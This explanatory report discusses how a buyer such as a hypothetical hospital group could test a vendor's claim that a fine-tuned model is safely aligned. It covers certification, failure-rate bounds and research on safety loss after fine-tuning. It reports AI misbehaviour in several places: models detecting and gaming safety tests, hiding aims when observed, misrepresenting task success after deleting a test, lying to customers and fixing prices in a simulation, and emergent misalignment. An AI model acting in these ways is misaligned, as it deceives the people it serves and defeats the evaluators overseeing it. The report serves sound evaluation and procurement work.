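# How buyers could verify vendor claims that a fine-tuned model is safely aligned

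## What is being sold and what the buyer cannot see

Much of the artificial intelligence (AI) that organisations buy has passed through more than one company. A developer trains a general-purpose language model, which produces text in reply to text. A vendor then trains it further for a particular job and sells the result, often with the assurance that it is "safe" or "aligned", meaning roughly that it pursues the aims and keeps to the limits its makers intended. To check that assurance, a buyer needs to know what the vendor changed, which model the vendor tested, and whether that is the model the buyer is now using.

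A hypothetical hospital group receives thousands of messages a week from patients about appointments, medicines and symptoms, more than its nurses can answer. A vendor offers a model to answer them. The vendor downloaded a published model, trained it further on old patient messages and clinicians' replies, and runs it on rented servers. The hospital group would send each message over the internet and receive a reply. The vendor advertises the model as "safely aligned". Before signing, the group's managers want to know whether the model will direct a patient with chest pain to emergency care and avoid telling patients to change their doses.

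### Base models and fine-tuning

A language model is a very large file of numbers called weights. They set the strength of the connections in a network of simple processing units, and so determine which output follows from which input. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the stages in which developers produce the weights. In pre-training, a developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the network for weeks or months, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors. Post-training then refines the model for use, with less computing and a good deal of human labour. The report uses "base model" only for the product of pre-training. Vendors use the term for whatever model they start from, which has usually had its developer's post-training too, and this wider sense is the one that matters to a buyer.

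Fine-tuning means training a base model further on a smaller dataset. In supervised fine-tuning, the vendor supplies inputs paired with the outputs it wants, in this case patient messages and clinicians' replies, and training adjusts the model's weights until its outputs resemble those examples. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores may reflect the preferences of human raters (reinforcement learning from human feedback) or come from an automatic check, such as a test of whether code works.

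Safety training uses these same methods to make the model behave safely, for example by declining dangerous requests or staying within set limits. Its effects are stored in the same weights that determine everything else the model does, so a vendor's fine-tuning can weaken them.

A vendor can fine-tune a model without retraining every weight. *LoRA* (2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which freezes the base weights and trains a small add-on, or adapter. For a table of weights W with *h* rows and *d* columns, the tuned model uses W′ = W + AB, where A has *h* rows and *r* columns, B has *r* rows and *d* columns, and *r* is far smaller than *h* or *d*. If *h* and *d* are both 4,096 and *r* is 8, the vendor trains 65,536 values instead of 16.8 million. For OpenAI's GPT-3, the method cut the number of trained values by a factor of up to 10,000.

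A small adapter can still change behaviour a great deal. *LoRA Without Regret*, from Thinking Machines, found that adapters matched full fine-tuning on datasets of the size typical in post-training, provided the experimenters got a few details right. *S-LoRA* (2023) put the number of existing adapters in the hundreds of thousands and presented a method for running thousands of them at once. A hosting company can keep many adapters beside one copy of the base, and the vendor can exchange one for another without customers such as the hospital group seeing any sign of it.

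The weights only partly determine what a patient reads. The vendor also writes standing instructions for the model, chooses its settings, may filter messages going in and out, and may connect it to tools or appointment records. Together with the weights, these make up the configuration. Editing one line of the instructions can change the replies without changing the weights.

### The parties and what each one knows

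The hospital case involves a base developer, a vendor, a hosting company whose servers run the model, a buyer, and the patients. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) counts the people affected by an AI supply chain as actors in it, along with those who contribute to it. The patients have the most at stake but are not party to the contract.

One firm often fills several of these roles. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 13,000 public documents to trace relationships among about 9,700 organisations, and describes cloud providers that also train models and distribute applications. Private deals do not appear in such documents, so a buyer may not find a vendor's suppliers in the map.

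Selling a fine-tuned version of someone else's model is an established business. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes two firms that tuned OpenAI models on their own legal data and sell the results as assistants for attorneys. In *AI Supply Chains*, Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) discuss a case closer to the hospital's, in which one company tunes another's model on data from two hospitals to build an app that summarises doctors' visits. They compare the result to a blended soup rather than a Lego construction, because nobody can easily work out from the finished model what went into it. They also note that when an upstream company updates its model, products built on it may break, and the downstream firm may be unable to reverse the damage. The hospital group is partly shielded from this because its vendor works from a downloaded copy that the base developer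 cannot alter, though the vendor still can.

Knowledge of the product is split among these companies. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) explains that the application developer and the model host both receive usage data, though customers often expect the host to treat it as private. In the hospital case, the base developer knows how it did the original safety training but doesn't see any of the patients' messages. The vendor knows what data it used for fine-tuning. Only the hospital group can find out what happened to a patient after a bad reply.

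### Three forms of delivery

What a buyer can inspect depends mostly on how the vendor delivers the model.

| Form of delivery | What the buyer gets | What the buyer can inspect | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | The model file, to run on the buyer's own machines | Outputs, weights and internal computations, on a copy that stays fixed | Training data and methods, unless the vendor discloses them |
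| Hosted access | A connection for sending inputs and receiving outputs | Outputs, and any settings the vendor exposes | Weights, adapters, the vendor's own instructions and filters, and any change to them |
| Finished application | A product with its own screens and functions | The application's behaviour as a user meets it | All of the above, and often which model is running |

Black-box access lets the buyer only send inputs and read outputs, while white-box access lets them examine the weights and internal computations. White-box access is very useful because the buyer can repeat a test on a model that has not changed. But the *International AI Safety Report* describes the inner workings of these models as poorly understood, and a hospital's technical staff will not find the rule about chest pain by reading the weights.

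The hospital group's case falls between these forms. The base is an open-weight model, meaning its developer published the weights, so the group could download it and examine it as closely as it liked. But the fine-tuned model it would be paying for is available only as hosted access. Any published test results for the base come from different weights than the ones that will be used to answer patients.

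### Evaluation, audit and certification

A brochure may say that a model has been "evaluated", "audited" or "certified", and these words mean different things. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluation as any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that run them. Sending the model 2,000 made-up patient messages and scoring the replies is an evaluation. The paper uses verification to mean confirming whether one specific claim is true, such as that the vendor removed patients' names from its tuning data. An audit is wider than either, because a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets a standard.

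Certification is a formal statement by a recognised body that a product or organisation met a standard. It can be no more reliable than the examination behind it, which may be minimal. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Assurance and Sustainability* reports that the US regulator of medical devices budgeted about half a day of engineering effort per device, and that the engineers reviewed paperwork without having the device itself. Anderson distinguishes assurance, which concerns whether a system will work and how anyone can be sure, from compliance, which concerns satisfying other people that it does. A buyer who asks only for a certificate may get compliance rather than assurance.

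According to Brundage and colleagues, an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if somebody has also audited the model it builds on. Their proposal focuses on frontier companies whose model weights are not public. It would probably not cover a small vendor that tunes an open-weight model for patient messages, or that model's original developer.

### The market for lemons

When buyers cannot see quality, the harm extends beyond those who choose badly, because good products can disappear from the market altogether. Akerlof (1970) showed this with second-hand cars in *The Market for "Lemons"*, whose title uses American slang for defective cars.

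When good products cost more to supply than bad ones, and sellers know which kind they have but buyers cannot tell before paying, both kinds sell at the same price. Buyers will then pay no more than the average product is worth to them.

In an illustrative version of the hospital's market, a sound model costs a vendor 80 to make and is worth 100 to the hospital group, while an unsound one costs 30 and is worth 40. If the group expects half the models on offer to be sound, the average model is worth 70 to it, so it offers at most 70. Vendors of sound models would lose 10 on each sale at that price, so they leave. Buyers who understand this expect only unsound models and offer at most 40. Each sale of a sound model would have made the buyer and vendor better off by a combined 20.

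Whether the market collapses depends on the share of models that buyers expect to be sound. If that share is *q*, buyers will pay up to 40 + 60*q*, which reaches 80 when *q* is two thirds, so a market where they expect three models in four to be sound can survive. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), written for the economics prize that Akerlof shared, gives the general condition that good sellers leave when they value a good product more than buyers value the average one. The outcome can be worse when there are many grades of quality. In one of Akerlof's examples, buyers value every car at one and a half times what it is worth to its owner. At any price *p*, only owners whose cars are worth *p* or less to them will sell. The average car on offer is then worth *p*/2 to its owner, and buyers will pay only three quarters of *p*, so no cars are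 sold at any price.

The premise of the lemons argument that fits AI models least well is probably that sellers know what they are selling. *The Economics of Information Security* (Anderson and Moore, 2006) applied the argument to software and noted that often even the vendor does not know how secure its product is. A vendor of a fine-tuned model may likewise never have checked whether it is safe, and so has no private knowledge that would make it withdraw a sound model. But buyers still have no reason to pay extra for safety they cannot see, and vendors have little reason to spend money on it, so the outcome is much the same as in a lemons market.

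Reputation might also rescue the market. Akerlof lists guarantees, brand names and licensing among the institutions that counteract uncertainty about quality. A brand works only if customers can notice poor quality and take their business elsewhere. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) had 330 people make 30 decisions each, such as whether a hotel review was genuine or a skin image showed cancer. Participants could decide for themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and lemons 15%. Participants learned after every decision whether it had been correct, but those who saw no information about the systems barely improved their estimates of how many were lemons.

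That result does not apply directly to the hospital group. The experimenters replaced the pool of systems after every decision, so nobody could get to know a particular one. The hospital group would deal with one vendor for months. But nobody will tell the group after each message whether the reply was right, and the failures it fears most may be rare.

### When a certificate repairs the market

A certificate can give buyers the missing information only if getting it costs vendors of unsound models sufficiently more than vendors of sound ones, a condition the economist Michael Spence showed for signals of quality in general. Suppose that in the hospital's market certified models sell for 100 and uncertified ones for 40. A vendor of sound models will seek the certificate if the whole process costs it no more than 20. A vendor of unsound models will stay out only if getting the certificate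 without fixing its model costs more than the 60 it would gain. If any vendor can get a certificate for a fee of 10, every vendor will buy one, and buyers will go back to offering 70.

Evaluators also make mistakes. Suppose half the models are sound, every vendor applies, and the evaluator passes all the sound models and some of the unsound ones. If certification is free, vendors of sound models can stay in business as long as no more than half the unsound models pass. If it costs 10 per model, that limit falls to one fifth, and if it costs 20, no unsound models can pass. More expensive certification therefore has to be more accurate, which is hard to achieve and has been a problem for the Common Criteria, the international standard for evaluating the security of IT products.

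How useful a label is also depends on how common lemons are in the market. In some conditions of their experiment, Erlei and colleagues displayed a high-accuracy label that every good system and a third of the lemons received. When three in ten systems were lemons, one in eight of the systems with the label was a lemon. That share rose to three in four when nine in ten systems were lemons. Participants earned significantly more with the label than without it when three or six in ten systems were lemons, but not when nine in ten were.

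Certifiers can also attract untrustworthy customers. Akerlof, writing about schools, observed that a certifier must be credible to be useful. Anderson and Moore report that about 3% of websites were malicious, compared with about 8% of those certified by one large vendor, so a hospital group that preferred sites certified by that vendor would have raised its risk. Dubious companies had more reason to buy the certificate, and even ordinary companies may shop around for the easiest certifier.

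Finally, the certificate must cover the property the buyer cares about and the product they receive. Akerlof's buyer takes home the car itself, but the hospital group receives only the model's replies. A vendor can therefore earn a certificate with one adapter, then load a cheaper one and keep charging the certified price.

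## Turning "safely aligned" into claims that can be tested

A claim is worth checking only if some possible finding would show it to be false. "Safely aligned" specifies neither a failure rate nor a model version, so an evaluator would have nothing to measure. If the hospital group's model told a patient to ignore chest pain, the vendor could answer that one bad reply in a million is still safe, or that it had meant an earlier version of the model.

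### The parts of a checkable claim

A vendor that makes a checkable claim specifies six things. It identifies the exact configuration, including the weights, instructions and filters. It defines the behaviour precisely enough that two people reading the same reply would usually agree on whether it occurred. "Tells a patient to change a prescribed dose" meets that standard, but "gives harmful advice" is too vague. The vendor also describes the use, for example messages in English from the group's adult patients. It gives a maximum rate for the behaviour and the level of confidence that its evidence supports. Finally, it states when the claim expires, either on a set date or after an event such as a change to the instructions.

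Defining the behaviour is the hardest of these, partly because alignment is easy to confuse with other properties. Suppose the model fails to send a patient with jaw pain and sweating to emergency care. It may lack the medical knowledge to recognise a possible heart attack, which is a failure of capability. It may get the same message right nine times in ten, which is a failure of reliability. Someone may have worded the message to trick it, in which case it lacks resistance to misuse. Or the vendor, fearing lawsuits, may have told it never to discuss emergencies, in which case the vendor's content policy is at fault. The failure is one of alignment if the model could have given the right reply but was pursuing another goal, such as keeping the patient reassured.

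Buyers can mistake evidence about one of these properties for evidence about another. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation*, which covers AI agents (models that carry out tasks in several steps), reports a substantial gap between being able to do a task and doing it consistently. A model that succeeds in 90% of independent attempts has a 99.999% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries, but only a 59% chance of succeeding in all five. A vendor that reports the best of several attempts is describing capability, not how consistently the model will work for patients, who each get one attempt.

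### One score can hide different behaviour

Vendors and researchers often report misbehaviour as a single rate. This is common in research on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. Researchers usually ask the model eight open-ended questions and measure the share of its answers that another language model judges to be misaligned.

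Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, compared that rate with results from their more detailed benchmark, EMERGE, whose 3,202 test items cover eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination, dangerous content and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets, producing 104 fine-tuned models, and measured how much the rate of each behaviour changed. If *r* is the rate before tuning and *r*′ the rate after, the shift is (*r*′ − *r*)/(1 − *r*). A behaviour that rises from 20% to 60% has a shift of 0.5, because it rose by 40 percentage points out of a possible 80.

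The single rate reflected the total amount of change fairly well but was a poor indicator of which behaviours had changed. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 in at least one behaviour, most often deception. Behaviour could shift even when the rate was zero. Averaged over the eight models, tuning on insecure computer code produced a rate of 0.00 on the eight questions but shifted discrimination by 0.18, and tuning on one mathematics dataset also produced a rate of 0.00 but shifted deception by 0.31.

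EMERGE also measures capability, since a model that has become less competent can look misaligned. Ministral-3-14B, the model with the largest overall shift, lost 6.7 percentage points on capability tests, so part of its apparent misalignment may be incompetence. The figures depend on language-model judges and on one training run for each combination of model and dataset, so the ranking of particular models is less certain than the finding that models with equal rates can behave differently.

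The hospital group should therefore ask for a separate result for each behaviour it fears, along with the base model's result on the same items. It would still need its own medical tests, because EMERGE leaves out questions from the subject a model was tuned on to detect misbehaviour that spreads beyond that subject.

### When there is no agreed right answer

Clinicians can write down the correct response to chest pain, but they cannot write an answer key for whether a model discusses assisted dying even-handedly or nudges patients towards the vendor's business partners. For such questions, Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, propose comparing the model with those of other companies. They ask all the models the same questions, convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculate how far the audited model's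 answers lie from the rest. They then use a statistical test to check whether that distance is larger than the ordinary spread among models. As a cross-check, a judge model scores the answers for traits such as evasiveness.

The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 stood out on 100 questions about topics sensitive in China when experimenters used its developer's own service, but not when they used the copy hosted by Amazon. Neither version stood out on 100 questions about contested American issues. A claim about "DeepSeek-R1" that left out the host could therefore be true of one service and false of the other, which is a good reason to put the configuration first in any claim.

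The method also detected the effects of fine-tuning. Arbabi and Kerschbaum trained a small Llama model on sets of answers in which 25%, 50%, 75% or all came from DeepSeek's own service. The measured deviation rose with the share of DeepSeek answers and was detectable after a single pass through the data.

This kind of comparison can show that a model is unusual, but not that it is wrong. Most of the comparison models came from Western companies, and Arbabi and Kerschbaum note that a different set could give different results. The comparison would also miss any fault that all the models share. If the hospital's vendor named the questions and the comparison models, it could still make the checkable claim that its model's answers on a list of contested topics differ from the other models' answers no more than those differ from one another.

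### Four kinds of claim

Even when the behaviour is well defined, "safe" may refer to how the model behaves with ordinary patients, how well it resists attackers, what it would do in untested situations, or how the vendor made it, and each of these needs different evidence.

| Kind of claim | What would refute it | What it leaves open if true |
|---|---|---|
| How often a behaviour occurs in ordinary use | A rate above the stated limit in a representative sample | Deliberate attacks, and uses outside the sample |
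| How well the model resists deliberate misuse | A successful attack within the stated effort and access | Attackers with more time, skill or access |
| That the model has no hidden or conditional aims | One confirmed situation in which it pursues a different aim | Nothing, but no set of tests can establish it |
| How the vendor trained the model | Training data or records that contradict the description | How the model behaves |

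*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) provides an example of a claim about ordinary use. It examined 8,600 real sessions in which models wrote software and found that the model severely misrepresented its success in about 2% of them. In one session, the model reported that it had converted a set of tests after deleting one it could not convert. The finding specifies a behaviour, a population and a rate, and other people could dispute it by classifying the sessions again.

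A true claim about training, even a documented one, doesn't guarantee that a model behaves well. A vendor could have clinicians approve every example in its tuning data and still deliver a model that behaves badly on messages unlike those examples.

### How much a clean test proves

Suppose an evaluator sends the model *n* messages and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the largest *p* that still gives a clean run at least 5% of the time, so it satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is approximately 3/*n*.

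With 3,000 clean tests, the bound is 0.1%. The true failure rate may be far lower, but the tests cannot rule out 0.1%, and at that rate a model that answers 100,000 patient messages a month would produce 100 failures. Lowering the bound to one failure a month would take 300,000 clean tests. A single failure among the 3,000 tests would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

The bound is looser for the cases that matter most. If one message in a hundred mentions chest pain, a random sample of 3,000 contains about 30 of them. Even if the model passes on all 30, its failure rate on chest pain could still be nearly 10%. An evaluator who wants to bound that rate at 0.1% has to test 3,000 messages about chest pain.

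The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent, that the scorer catches every failure, and that the test messages come from the same population as real ones. Ten rewordings of each of 300 messages are not 3,000 independent tests. If the scorer misses half of all failures, the bound doubles.

Drawing tests from real use is the hardest condition to meet. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) gives three reasons why ordinary test results may not match behaviour after release: tests cover too little, their prompts are unrepresentative, and models sometimes infer that they are being tested. OpenAI instead takes real conversations, removes identifying details, and has the new model continue them. It acknowledges elsewhere that outside evaluators can rarely do this because companies usually cannot share private conversations. The hospital group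 is better placed than most buyers because it already holds thousands of its patients' messages, though it would need a lawful way to use them.

Random tests cannot show that a model resists misuse, however many are run, because an attacker searches for a message that works and can then send it repeatedly or publish it. If one wording in ten million defeats the safeguards, 3,000 random tests will almost certainly miss it, but a determined person may find it in an afternoon. A vendor can make a claim of resistance checkable by stating how much effort the attackers in its tests made and what skill and access they had.

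### The slogan rewritten

With illustrative numbers, the hospital's vendor could replace "safely aligned" with these four claims, each about a named configuration and each lapsing after six months or at any change to that configuration:

- When adult patients of the group describe chest pain in ordinary messages, the model fails to direct them to emergency care less than 0.1% of the time, with 95% confidence.
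- Five specialists of the group's choosing, each working for 40 hours with the access a patient has, will not get the model to disclose another patient's records.
- Across 10,000 pairs of messages that differ only in a cue the evaluator picks, such as the patient's insurer or a drug's brand name, the cue raises the rate of advice to change a dose by no more than 0.1 percentage points.
- The vendor tuned the model only on a set of 40,000 messages and replies that it has lodged with the evaluator, and a clinician approved every reply.

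The claim about cues is much narrower than "the model has no hidden aims", because it covers only the cues the evaluator thought to try. Conditional misalignment (bad behaviour that appears only when certain cues are present) may depend on other cues. The vendor can give evidence for the narrow claim, but evidence for the broad one is hard to get even in principle.

### Hubinger's argument about behavioural tests

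The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger explained the difficulty in *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023). Hubinger argues that tests of behaviour can support claims about what a model is able to do much better than claims about what it is inclined to do. The argument has five steps:

1. A capability evaluation asks whether a model could do something if it were trying to. An alignment evaluation asks in what circumstances it would try.
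2. In an ordinary test, nothing penalises a model for giving a misleading answer. A model that knows it is in a test and has a reason to mislead can give whatever answer will satisfy the evaluator.
3. Evaluators cannot count on disguising the test. Some things are easier to check than to fabricate. A model could, for instance, wait until it sees the factors of a very large number, which it could verify at once but the evaluator could not produce.
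4. For capability there is a remedy, which is to train the model on the task before testing it. If it was hiding an ability, training should bring the ability out, unless the model can interfere with its own training, which Hubinger expects to be hard.
5. That remedy does not work for alignment. Training a model to do something and then watching it succeed reveals nothing about whether it would have done so unprompted.

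Anyone who relies on a clean alignment test must therefore already believe, on other grounds, that the model is not gaming the test.

One objection is that the argument assumes the model has a motive to hide its aims. Hubinger thought it quite likely that advanced models would hide their own aims by behaving well when observed. Someone who thinks this improbable in a modest model tuned to answer patients can reasonably give more weight to a test that finds no problems, but they need a reason for thinking so that doesn't depend on the test.

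Another objection is that if a model with hidden aims treats every situation as a possible test until it sees overwhelming evidence otherwise, it will also behave well in nearly all real use. This gives some support to a claim about how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use, but none to a claim that it has no hidden aims, because the remaining cases are the ones in which it is confident that nobody will catch it.

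The argument also doesn't make a bad result less useful. Anthropic's system card for its model Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) describes a simulated vending-machine business that the firm Andon Labs used mainly to test capability. The model lied to customers about refunds and tried to fix prices with competitors. Its instructions had urged it to do whatever it took to maximise profit, and it might behave differently under milder ones, but the result would still refute a claim that the model never deceives customers.

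Developers have tried to close the gap by adding a claim about capability. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on the same model argues separately that the alignment assessment found no dangerous hidden goals and that the model could not undermine that assessment, partly because it was unreliable on complex tasks. The capability claim addresses Hubinger's point directly, but it gets weaker as models improve. Hubinger suggested testing how well people understand a model's internal workings, though in 2023 nobody knew how to do that reliably.

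Hubinger also pointed out that capability tests could provide most of the evidence for safety while models were too weak to cause a catastrophe. That does not help the hospital group, because even a model with no rare abilities can tell a patient to double a dose.

### Models that recognise tests

Hubinger's second and third steps depend on models being able to tell a test from real use, and by 2026 many could. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records of conversations and tasks, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were tests. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores ran from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model did best within each of the three commercial families. The four open models, the sort a small vendor might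 start from, scored 0.78 to 0.81. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports similar abilities in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Li and colleagues asked the models outright, so their scores show what models can recognise when asked, not what they notice unprompted. A buyer may not be able to tell from the replies whether a model has noticed that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that the internal activity of six open-weight models distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones, yet at least 93.9% of each model's outputs in a test of honesty gave no hint that it had noticed.

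The evidence on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. In one experiment cited in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), adding or removing a model's reasoning about being tested changed how often it acted covertly. In another, similar changes had little or no effect on the answers of open-weight models. According to research summarised in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities, so a high score for one does not imply a high score for the other.

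Recognizing a test can also make a model look less safe than it is, the opposite of what Hubinger feared. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in comparable real use at OpenAI, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did. Stating the right purpose moved results substantially in one direction, and stating a wrong one moved them substantially in the other. The models may have failed partly because they misjudged what the evaluators wanted.

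A small experiment from November 2026 suggests that newer models may cheat less when told they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) placed two Anthropic models in an environment that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line announcing a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of attempts to 7%, but its predecessor's only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and this comparison covers a single environment. If the effect holds more widely, a vendor could get a better result just by telling the model it was being tested.

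Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo had examined early versions in January 2026 and found no serious misalignment, but in their summary of the work, Apollo and Anthropic ask readers not to count it as evidence for or against the model's alignment. After purchase, the hospital group could partly check whether the model's recognition of tests had skewed the vendor's results by having clinicians score a random sample of real replies and comparing the failure rate with the one the vendor reported.

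## Why a safe base model does not guarantee a safe fine-tuned model

Good safety results for a base model do not guarantee that a fine-tuned version is safe. A vendor may still argue that its product is safe without all this testing, because the base model's developer has published good safety results and the vendor changed the model only slightly. The hospital group might find this persuasive, since the adapter in the earlier example had only 0.4% as many values as the table of weights it modified.

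A safety result applies only to the weights tested. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that versions derived from a published model may fail an evaluation that the original passed, and that no mechanism exists for evaluating them before people use them. Researchers have measured how well safety carries over by testing models before and after fine-tuning.

### Harmless data can weaken safety training

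Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning can make a model less safe even when the training data is harmless. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two collections of everyday instructions and answers. Both models gave more harmful responses than before, as Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) recount in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*.

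Ordinary fine-tuning does not penalise a model for losing its earlier habits, a loss researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) describes earlier work in which safety-trained models occupy a "safe basin", a region of possible weight settings, and training for a new task pushes them out of it. The paper adds that the examples responsible are hard to screen out because they contain no harmful text for filters to detect.

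Fraser and colleagues tested two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. They fine-tuned each on versions of the Alpaca and Dolly datasets without safety-related questions, and repeated every run five times, changing only the random seed, which controls the randomness in training. They saved a copy of the model after each of five passes through the data. They gave each copy 440 requests that a safe model should decline and used a judge model to count how many it fulfilled. Fine-tuning substantially increased the share of requests fulfilled for both models on both datasets.

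The content of the answers mattered more than the act of training. When the experimenters tuned the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions, the result was much less harmful than when they tuned it on the human-written answers. The hospital's vendor tunes on clinicians' replies, which are probably quite unlike what the base model would have written.

The scores also varied from run to run. In the most extreme case, the Llama model tuned on Dolly for four passes fulfilled 73% of the harmful requests with one seed and 82% with another. Some of that gap came from randomness in the answers, and repeated tests of one fine-tuned model generally varied more than repeated tests of its base. A vendor that trains five versions and reports the best score can therefore make its method look several points safer than it is. Retraining, even on identical data, produces a new model, and the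 old score may not apply to it.

How much safety a model loses also depends on the fine-tuning task. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a safety-trained LLaMA2-7B separately on three harmless datasets. The model then complied with 66% of harmful requests after training on school mathematics problems, 46% after Python programming and 6% after sorting film reviews into positive and negative. Because the base model was the same each time, a buyer could not have used its safety record to predict which of these rates to expect.

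### Medical models compared with their bases

The hospital group can learn more from comparisons between medical models and the general models they came from. In *JMedEthicBench*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used language models to write conversations in Japanese designed to draw a model into breaching the Japan Medical Association's ethical guidelines. They tested 22 models on 2,345 of these conversations, each of which lasted three turns and grew more harmful as it went on. Two judge models scored every reply from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (safest).

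In conversations designed as deliberate attacks, Qwen3-8B had an average safety score of 5.60, and II-Medical-8B, a medical model tuned from it, averaged 4.50. Qwen3-32B averaged 6.40 and its medical version 4.85. The larger base model was safer, but tuning lowered its score more, so its medical version scored below the base Qwen3-8B. Both pairs belong to one medical family, and the attacks test how well a model resists misuse more than how it treats ordinary patients.

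In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, Shen, Wu and Yu (2026) tested seven models under conditions closer to ordinary use. The models included Qwen3-8B and a version of it tuned on medical texts. They presented each case once as a tidy clinical summary and once with a complication typical of real patients. On one set of tidy cases, each model recovered 92.5% to 95% of the relevant facts.

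The differences appeared in stress tests. In one set of 40 cases, the patient's account contradicted the evidence, such as when a patient denied drinking but blood tests pointed to alcohol damage. The base model reversed 27% of the judgements it had previously got right, and the medical version reversed half of its own, 14 out of 28. When patients described symptoms in everyday words, the medical version changed 29% of its correct judgements about urgency, compared with 21% for the base model. Another test used 40 pairs of patients who differed only in details such as gender or place of residence. The medical version judged the two patients differently in 13 pairs, compared with 6 for the base model.

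Each test had only forty cases, written by clinicians at a single institution. These are also failures of reliability and capability more than of alignment. But the hospital group's patients write in everyday words and sometimes insist that nothing is wrong, so a buyer would need to know about these failures either way.

A larger comparison found no consistent change in safety after medical fine-tuning. Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, gave 72 models 270 harmful instructions for a simulated robot in a patient's room, such as to ignore an emergency alarm. Of the 14 medical models they could pair with general counterparts, seven broke medical ethics less often than their counterparts. The average violation rate was 3.4 percentage points lower for the medical models, but the difference was not statistically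 significant. The UltraMedical models consistently improved, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models got worse. The small version of MedGemma got worse, and the large version improved.

The vendor's base model may be unsafe before fine-tuning. In the same study, the median open-weight model broke medical ethics in 73% of its responses, compared with 24% for the median proprietary model. Fine-tuning such an open-weight model without changing its safety would still produce a model that often broke medical ethics.

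### Fine-tuned models that people have published

Models tuned for an experiment may not resemble those that people share. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) compared seven derivatives of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and four of Qwen3-1.7B with the originals, using models from Hugging Face, the main website for publishing them. They ran 15 public benchmarks covering harmful requests, cyber misuse, needless refusals and general ability.

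One Llama derivative's score on harmful requests, out of 100, fell by 14.2 points, while another's rose by 6.2. Among the Qwen derivatives, one score fell by 13.5 points and another rose by 18.5. The model with the largest gain also did 29.7 points worse on needless refusals, so much of its apparent safety may have come from refusing more requests in general. General ability fell in all 11 derivatives.

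A model's stated purpose was a poor predictor of how its safety had changed. A Llama derivative whose maker had deliberately removed its refusals lost 1.9 points on harmful requests, while one tuned for coding lost 3.1.

Han and Takahashi report an average loss of 4.9 points for the Llama group, but this includes a version of Llama from before its safety training. Without that version, the average loss is about 3.1 points. Neither average estimates what happens to a typical fine-tuned model, because Han and Takahashi favoured well-documented models and deliberately included some unsafe ones. The spread of results is more useful to a buyer, because it shows that models with the same base can score very differently.

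### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Most of the tests so far measure whether a model still refuses requests it should refuse. Fine-tuning can also cause emergent misalignment, in which a model misbehaves in ways that do not appear in its training data. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to answer programming requests with insecure code. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. One interpretation is that the model learns to act as a generally bad character who, among other things, writes insecure code.

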